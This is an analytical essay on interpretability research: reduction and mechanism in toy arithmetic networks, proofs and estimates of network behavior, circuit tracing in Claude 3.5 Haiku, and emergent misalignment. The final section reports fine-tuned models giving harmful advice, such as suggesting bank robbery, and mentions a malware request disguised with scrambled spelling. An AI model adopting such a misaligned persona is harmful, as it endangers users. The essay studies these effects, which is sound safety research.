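This looks like the multiple realization that Fodor used against reduction, but it causes trouble for bridge laws only if the theory uses a term for something between input and answer. The behavioral theory mentions only inputs and answers, and the same bridge laws connect these to the numbers in every network. The two kinds of network differ in the steps between. If the theory included a term for one of those steps, such as "the network computes the sum of the angles", no single pattern of activations would correspond to it in all the networks. Even two Clock networks may use different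 values of k. A reductionist can therefore keep one set of bridge laws for what the networks do, but needs a separate derivation for each kind.

### When do two networks work in the same way?

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different depends on how much detail the description includes. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. The table for 100 + 20 shows roughly how this works. With k = 14, the answers 7 and 112 are nearly tied, as are others about eight steps apart. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every set. Neurons in one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks showed this spacing. But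 a description general enough to cover both algorithms leaves out the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and without that factor nobody could predict which sums a damaged Pizza network will get wrong.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a definition of equivalent interpretations that does not require describing the algorithms first. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this for two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that do not matter for the task, then compare activations. If the networks work the same way, a variant should be no closer to its original than to the other network. The score is near 1 when variants are about as close to the other network as to their originals, and near 0 when each variant is always closer to its original.

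They tried the test on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same procedure scored high. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average against one another and 0.01 against the counting procedures. In language models that complete a sentence with the right person's name, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of models and 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies of how those models do the task.

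The test is useful because researchers could study a small model in place of a large one if the two were equivalent. But they must first find out which parts of a network matter for the task. Sun and Toneva also argue that equivalence makes sense only relative to a chosen level of detail, so their definition does not settle whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two. Given scores such as 0.43, the answer may be a matter of degree.

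### Proofs about a network's accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) comes nearest to a derivational reduction for a trained network. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. The researchers wanted to use each network's weights to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

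They first studied one network and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one smaller, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The network then copies that number.

Each proof combines a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights with a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any network of this design. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, and the number of arithmetic operations in that run serves as the proof's length. Gross and colleagues devised 102 such proof strategies.

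The longest proof checks all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. A much shorter one checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that a network that handles all the relevant sequences of this kind correctly also handles those with more different numbers. Still shorter proofs use more of what they had learned about the mechanism, for example that the last number hardly affects how attention ranks the others. A proof has to assume the worst possible behavior for any part of the network it leaves unexamined.

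| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for combining worst cases more carefully | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify the path that bypasses attention, with only a crude limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

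The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Gross and colleagues also estimated how much of a network's behavior each proof leaves unexplained, and found that shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter when the simplified description was closer to what the network does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test of mechanistic explanations in general, since a good explanation should give a tight guarantee from a short proof.

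The trade-off is less favorable to reduction. The proofs that used the most understanding guaranteed an accuracy of 70 percent or less for networks that were almost always right. Small errors in each simplified part mostly cancel out or stay small in the real network, but one cannot assume this in a proof without a reason. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices at once and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up. Their networks had one layer, and the problem would be worse in networks with many layers.

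The premises of these proofs are the weights and the mathematics of the network's design, not the mechanism. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the mechanism to decide which cases to group together and which parts to simplify. If they had misunderstood it, the proofs would still be valid, but the guarantees would be poor. In practice they had to understand the mechanism first, because the only proof that did without it was far too long for its approach to be useful on larger networks.

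### Estimates instead of proofs

One response to the problem of worst cases is to give up certainty. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on proofs, now looks for ways to estimate a network's behavior from its weights without running it on examples. According to *ARC progress update*, the center narrowed its goal in 2025 to beating random sampling, the ordinary method of trying many inputs and averaging the results.

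Deriving behavior from weights has succeeded for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their method starts from a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, and the neuron passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. This can be calculated without trying any inputs. In a real network, the activations depart from a bell curve and depend on one another, so the method also tracks several corrections.

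Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers of n neurons each, the method can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling. Their proof covers neurons with polynomial formulas, but the method also worked on the more common type in the example. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that it often took longer to run, because the researchers had not optimized it for the hardware. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as sampling N inputs would take, it could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent, whereas sampling would almost always miss such events.

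The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from June 2026, acknowledges that the methods break down as the number of layers grows and invites others to improve them. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* sets networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons as the test, with entries due by October 17, 2026.

Training is a greater obstacle than size. The random networks with four hidden layers had about 328,000 weights, but the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes trained networks with a few hundred weights that its researchers cannot yet handle. These networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

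| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 case in 13,000 | Calculated the error rate from the weights almost exactly |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and more or less understood the network |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Explained some neurons, but could not produce an adequate estimate |

For the smallest network, they divided the possible inputs into a few regions, in each of which the network's output follows a simple formula. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so this approach fails for the largest network. For that network, they looked for a mechanism and found neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest number with one item left out. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But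 most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one, so a plausible mechanism did not match the trained network's accuracy.

For random networks, one can derive behavior from weights without first finding a mechanism, at least approximately and on average. The derivation relies on statistical assumptions, as Nagel's derivation of the gas law does. It works because random weights have no special arrangement that the averages would miss. Training creates such arrangements, like the five frequencies in the network that adds. The Alignment Research Center expects its method to need extra "advice" for trained networks about which departures from the bell curve matter. That advice would serve much of the same purpose as knowledge of a mechanism did in the proofs, although an algorithm might supply it in a form that no person could read as an explanation.

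## Tracing circuits in a large language model

In 2025 a team at the AI company Anthropic traced, one prompt at a time, the steps by which a language model got from the prompt to its next word. This was a narrower aim than deriving the whole network's behavior from its weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

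### From a prompt to a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and neurons then process the information at each position. Single neurons are poor units for an explanation because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. The Anthropic team therefore looked for features, which are patterns in a network's activations that seem to stand for some property of the text. They then looked for circuits, or sets of connected features that carry out a particular computation. The procedure has seven steps:

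1. Learn the features. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons while keeping most of its own features at zero. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token on average.
2. Build a replacement model. The features take the place of the neurons, and the rest of the original model stays as it was.
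3. Correct the replacement for one prompt. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and freeze attention as it was in that run. Wherever the features' output differs from the neurons' output, they add the difference back as an error term.
4. Draw a graph. It has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output. Arrows show how much one node raises or lowers another. The team calls this an attribution graph.
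5. Prune the graph by removing nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group those that play a similar part.
7. Test the graph by changing the features' patterns in the original model.

"Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to its own layer and to every later one. If a(k) lists the activations of the features in layer k, the transcoder estimates the neurons' output in layer ℓ as

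ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a(1) + W(2→ℓ)a(2) + ... + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

where each W is a table of numbers fixed by the transcoder's training.

The value of an arrow in the graph is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight between the two features. Because attention is frozen, a feature's total input is the sum of the values of the arrows that lead to it. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the input of a "Texas" feature. Everything else adds −0.5, so the total is 1.5, and the "Texas" feature becomes active if its threshold is lower than that.

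Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behavior the graph explains by about 20 percent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so people have to group them before they can read it.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might simply have memorized a similar sentence. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew suggested that it does take two steps, with a shortcut alongside:

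- Features for Dallas activate features related to Texas.
- In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate features that favor naming a capital.
- The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together raise the probability of "Austin", partly through a group of "say Austin" features.
- One arrow runs straight from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas.

The researchers named these groups themselves. The "Texas" group had no single feature that meant simply "Texas", but several for different Texas-related contexts, including one for the state's law and government. One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on texts about landmarks in central Texas, and the researchers put it there because it raises "Austin" more than any other output. They chose the labels and groups before running the tests, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

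To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their original values.

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | The "Texas" and "say Austin" features weaken, and "say a capital" hardly changes. The model names other state capitals. |
| Inhibit "capital" | The "say a capital" and "say Austin" features weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes. |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model answers with words that are not capitals. |
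| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento". |

The researchers took the California features from the same question asked about Oakland. This swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer with the capital of the state that the researchers had put in. Swaps also worked with places that are not U.S. states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

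The other results are weaker evidence than they look, because some of them follow from the method. If the graph has a direct arrow from one feature to another, inhibiting the first will almost certainly weaken the second, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the arrow. Effects further along, especially on the answer, are the real test. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that they usually tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and that setting features to zero was often not enough to change the answer. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of an effect's direction than of its typical size.

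### How a language model adds

The method can also be compared with the work on small networks that add. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses two main kinds of path in parallel. One estimates the sum at around 92, while the other computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining these results gives 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final digit 6, the last digit of the answer changed, but the estimate of its size changed little. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same pattern, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading much into such patterns.

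There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could check their labels for arithmetic features by finding out exactly which sums activate each one. They discovered that they had mislabeled many features when relying only on sample texts. For instance, they had labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5". Labels such as "Texas" rest on sample texts alone, so some of them are probably wrong in similar ways.

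### Entities, activities and organization

Machamer, Darden and Craver would ask what entities the mechanism contains, what they do and how they are organized. The entities here are features, which belong to the transcoder and not to the original model. Lindsey and colleagues could change the original model's answer by adding a feature's pattern to its activations. This shows that the pattern can have real effects, but not that the model's computation is divided into these units. Franklin-Hall raised the same problem with her example of a neuron cut into four chunks.

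The graph contains only two activities, raising and lowering a feature's activation. Both bottom out in multiplication and addition, which need no further explanation. But the graph leaves a gap between that arithmetic and the statement "Dallas activates Texas", because it does not show how the model's neurons retrieve the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Biologists were in a similar position in 1961, when they knew that poly-U yields phenylalanine but not how.

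The account is strongest on organization. The graph gives the order of the steps, the layers and text positions where they happen, and which paths run in parallel. Timing can matter a great deal. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing such features at the line break altered the last word of the second line, but changing them at other positions had no effect.

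The graphs break the continuity that Machamer and colleagues require in three places:

- Error terms have no arrows leading into them. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.
- Attention is frozen, so a graph shows what information moved and not why. After a text about Aunt Sally, the model completes "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer. It does not show that attention picked out that word because it had followed "Aunt".
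- Inactive features do not appear. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. If the model makes up an answer about someone whose name it recognizes, part of the explanation is that these features are off, and the graph leaves them out.

The Dallas graph is a mechanism sketch, since nobody can yet fill in the error terms or the missing account of attention. Its outline works like a schema in one respect, because a researcher can replace Dallas, Texas and Austin with Oakland, California and Sacramento and predict the result of a swap.

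### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own rough judgment on prompts they chose, so it does not show how well the method would work on ordinary uses of the model. They describe their published cases as successes and add that even these capture only a small part of the mechanisms involved.

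Several other figures come from the methods paper, and most of them are for an 18-layer research model with a transcoder of 10 million features. The last two are for a single example graph and are not averages over many prompts.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Error in reproducing the neurons' output | 11.5% in the research model, 21.7% in Haiku |
| How often the uncorrected replacement model chose the same next token | 50% |
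| Share of the input to important nodes that came from features or tokens, not error terms | 0.80 in one example graph |
| Share of the influence on the output that they could trace all the way back to the prompt | 0.61 in the same graph |

The 50 percent figure is for fairly difficult prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. After step 3, the replacement always gives the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that it works in the same way, because the error terms guarantee the match however bad the features are.

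A better test is whether the graph predicts the effects of disturbing the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features in the same order. When they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers, which is a particular problem for explanations with many steps.

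### Features that split, and features that change

In Nagel's terms, a label such as "Texas" works like a bridge law, so it would be convenient if each concept had one feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, a general feature is not active on cases that a more specific feature covers, which might leave a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles.

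Grouping features by hand avoids the problem of feature splitting for one prompt, but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because different members of a group may be active for each prompt.

Features can also change when researchers repeat the training with a different random start. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) of sparse autoencoders, an earlier type of feature-learning network that reconstructs a model's activations at one place. Individual features differed between training runs, but the spaces that sets of features covered together were reproducible. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same town using different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other northeast and northwest. If features are like the surveyors' directions,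 a mechanist should look for the entities in the spaces that sets of features cover, not in single features.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that sparse autoencoders that reconstruct activations better with fewer active features are not reliably more useful in practice. If researchers already know which concept they want and have labeled examples, simpler methods often detect it better. Learned features are most useful for finding things that researchers had not thought to look for.

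Cross-layer transcoders have another weakness that is relevant to the Dallas example. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tested them on a small logical network whose true mechanism was known. It reports that a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links that gives the same output. The usual penalty for having many active features can encourage this. In preliminary evidence from real language models, single-layer transcoders sometimes imply a very different circuit for the same behavior than cross-layer transcoders do.

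Ameisen and colleagues had already seen something similar on a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. Single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version moved them all into the first layer. That makes a graph easier to read, but it can hide steps that the original model takes. The direct arrow from Dallas to "say Austin" in the Dallas graph is therefore the one to doubt, because it might stand for a longer path. The Texas step is better supported, because this bias tends to remove intermediate steps rather than add them, and the California swap gave independent evidence for it.

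### Relevance, role and organization

Even with better features, ablation could understate how much a component matters in normal operation, because later parts of the model can partly make up for its loss. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda that found this effect when researchers ablated attention heads (units that move information between positions). The amount of compensation varied from input to input.

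Silencing a part can also lead researchers to overestimate what the part itself contributes. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's song at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. The song was disrupted at first because the sudden loss upset other regions that depend on this one.

For these reasons Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims that people often confuse. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behavior. Its causal role is the particular operation it performs. A mechanism's organization is how these roles depend on one another. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the Dallas experiments provide some evidence for all three.

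| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence in the Dallas example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The behavior changes when the component does | Inhibiting "Dallas" changes the answer |
| Role | A result that one account of the component predicts and its rivals do not | Replacing Texas with California gives "Sacramento" |
| Organization | Interventions that reveal which roles depend on which | Inhibiting "Dallas" weakens "Texas" but not "say a capital" |

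The graph has a two-step path through Texas and a shortcut, but the experiments in the table do not show whether either could produce "Austin" without the other. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists answered a similar question in mice. A region on each side of the brain maintains the plan for a movement during a delay. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. So either side can maintain the plan, and one can restore the other. A similar experiment on Haiku would block the Texas path, then the shortcut, and then both.

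Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of component as a hypothesis as well, and checking which parts of an explanation stay the same under other conditions. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), for example, followed the circuit that language models use to complete a sentence with the right person's name. It found that individual components changed during training, sometimes late, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in models of very different sizes, although larger models used more components. An explanation in terms of the roles components play may therefore hold for many models, even if a list of components holds for only one.

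I think these distinctions are more useful for judging interpretability than asking whether an experiment "worked". The mechanist standard of "entities, activities and organization" describes a finished explanation, and Hu and colleagues make it practical by asking what each experiment adds to that explanation. The distinctions don't solve the problem of finding the right units or provide a rule for when a researcher has checked enough alternatives.

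### What newer methods have improved

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied it to how GPT-2, an older model, judges which of two numbers is greater. The replication supported the method's ability to find interesting structure, though a transcoder may divide up a mechanism differently from other approaches. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* adapted the method to a model trained on protein sequences and reports that this version recovered 82 to 89 percent of the original model's performance.

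Grouping features by hand still takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt, according to *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which describes an attempt to automate this step on the Dallas graph. The method tests how features respond to additional prompts and groups those that respond alike, so the groups depend less on what a person expects to see.

Much of the newer work that Barez and colleagues survey addresses the gaps in these graphs. For attention, Draye and colleagues (2026) retrained a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. The retrained model's performance stayed close to the original's, and fewer components connected one feature to the next, which made its attribution graphs easier to follow. This leaves less of the mechanism to explain, but it does not explain why each head attends to the tokens it does.

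Error terms disappear if researchers search the original model directly, without a replacement. One technique runs the model on a prompt and on an altered version of it, and then estimates how much each connection contributed to the difference in output:

importance ≈ (rate at which the output changes with the signal) × (signal on the original prompt − signal on the altered prompt)

Some techniques can score every connection in the model with two forward runs and one backward calculation, whereas testing connections separately takes a run for each. Researchers had mostly used such techniques on sets of similar prompts, but in 2026 Wu and Barez extended one to single prompts, including complicated questions in ordinary language. Its nodes are the model's actual attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, most of which have no clear meaning. Researchers can use more readable parts instead,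 but then they have to include error terms.

Another approach uses operations, rather than features, as the basic units. A sparse mixture of linear transforms replaces a block of neurons with a set of simple transformations, only a few of which are active at a time. In a network that adds by moving around a circle, a single rotation could represent the addition, instead of many features for particular numbers. Such a transformation is closer than a feature to what Machamer and colleagues call an activity. But the transformations are large tables of numbers and can be hard to interpret.

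Gao and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to be easier to explain by making most of their weights exactly zero, so that each neuron receives input from far fewer others. The circuits for particular tasks became much smaller, and ablation confirmed that they were necessary and sufficient for those tasks. Setting more weights to zero made the models worse at their tasks, though a larger model could regain some of the lost ability and still have small circuits. Keeping the circuits understandable is still difficult in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training takes far more computation than usual. The method also produces new models, so it does not explain existing ones such as Haiku.

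## Emergent misalignment: linking behavior, internals and training data

An attribution graph shows steps inside a finished model, but not how training produced them. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The finding has led researchers to study a model's training data, internals and behavior together. Their attempts to explain it are a good place to look for an interfield theory in the study of AI, if the field has anything like one.

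### A narrow task with broad effects

Betley and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with a reply that had a security flaw the user had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the user wanted for educational purposes. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. In the educational control, the model still learned to write insecure code, so flawed code alone cannot explain the broad misalignment.

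To measure misalignment, researchers usually ask a model eight open-ended questions many times. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested four smaller models this way, collecting 30 answers to each question. The models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, but at most once in 240 answers after training on good answers in the same areas.

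Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on several other subjects. When a user needed cash quickly, a model they had trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Behavioral tests can rule out some explanations. Wang and colleagues got similar results with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the cause was not simply a loss of training to refuse harmful requests. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, so it does not depend on copying text by a malicious author. But behavioral tests can't show what connects faulty code to bank robbery inside the network.

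### Persona features and a shared direction

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the connection. They measured the features' activity on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then tested these by steering, as in the Dallas experiments, adding a feature's pattern to the model's activations to strengthen the feature or subtracting the pattern to weaken it. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

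They proposed that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, during pre-training, its initial training on a huge collection of text. In their explanation, fine-tuning that rewards bad advice on one subject strengthens a villain, because this makes such advice more likely. A villain's bad behavior isn't limited to one subject, so the model starts to behave badly on others too.

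The feature could also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored 0 percent for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when the share of bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the steering experiments in their four models. They selected 126 features, partly by reading descriptions of what each one responds to, and 25 of these could cause misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62 percent, compared with 35 percent from fine-tuning. Features chosen at random had almost no such effect. However, how much a feature's activity rose during fine-tuning did not predict how well steering with it worked, and some features that were good at causing misalignment were poor at removing it. Steering therefore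 shows that a feature can change behavior, but not that fine-tuning changed the behavior through that feature.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method. They subtracted a model's average activations over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones, which gave a direction in activation space. Wang and colleagues report that adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from models fine-tuned on different data made them more aligned. The directions from different training sets were also similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means directions at right angles). Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, found that different narrow tasks also changed the weights in similar ways.

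Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the shared direction also covers training sets in different formats.

| Training sets compared | Model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
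| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |

An intervention on an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice confirmed the difference. The model gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 percent. The shared direction therefore applies to several kinds of advice and conversation but not to insecure code, the case that started this research.

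### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) developed the idea of personas into a general theory of AI assistants. According to this theory, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The theory predicts that training a model on a reply to a request will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way.

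One can express the idea with Bayes' rule for updating on evidence:

new odds of malice = old odds × (chance of the reply from a malicious character ÷ chance of the reply from a helpful one)

Suppose a malicious programmer inserts an unrequested flaw half the time, and a helpful one does so once in a thousand times. Each example of such a flaw then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 500. If those odds start at 1 to 10,000, one example raises them to 1 to 20 and a second raises them to 25 to 1. If the user asks for flawed code, both programmers are likely to provide it, so the odds hardly change. This would explain why the educational control was harmless.

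These numbers are invented, and training need not follow the formula. Taken literally, they imply that a handful of examples would make the model malicious almost all the time. Vetter and colleagues used thousands of examples, but their models gave misaligned answers at most about a third of the time.

Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 pre-training study by Tice and colleagues. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. This supports the claim that assistants draw on characters in their training text.

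The theory is harder to test when an assistant does something that no plausible character would do, such as contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a consistent character and failing. That may be true, but if researchers can attribute any strange behavior to a poor portrayal, very little could count against the theory. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the theory explains, and they warn that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is.

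Other researchers use personas differently. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found that training a model to play an explicit character caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than training it on incorrect answers. They acknowledge that their evidence about the model's internals is only correlational. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning partly destroys a model's ability to keep characters distinct. When their fine-tuned models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and gave less consistent answers when asked again. In one large model, activations for different characters also varied along fewer dimensions. This finding adds to the persona selection model without contradicting it, because a model could both favor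 a villain and become worse at portraying other characters.

### From features back to training data

If persona features come from pre-training, some pre-training text should activate them strongly. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from a public collection, because the companies that made the four models they studied have not published their training data. The documents that most strongly activated the features included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

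Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on these documents. When they used the human-written text, lightly cleaned and paired with suitable questions, the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6 percent, and many answers became incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the documents, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4 percent, with fewer than a tenth of the answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents gave a rate of 4.0 percent. Both the villainous content and the form of the text therefore affect the rate. Vetter and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the content. Their figures support this for Gemma 3 but not for Gemma 2, where the rate was 6.3 percent with the selected documents and 3.8 percent with random ones.

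Reddy and colleagues connected training data to behavior without using personas. For any piece of text, one can calculate a gradient, which tells how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error in predicting that text. Training on text A moves the weights a small step η against its gradient g(A). The error on another text B then changes by approximately

−η × g(A) · g(B)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on A makes the model more likely to produce B.

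Reddy and colleagues compared 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient matches the harmful answers better 60 percent of the time in a Qwen model and 87 percent in a Mistral model, compared with 50 percent by chance. This is evidence of a link between faulty code and unrelated harmful answers, though a weak one in Qwen. Because these models had already been trained on the insecure code, the figures do not show that the link existed before that training.

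### Evidence against a general persona

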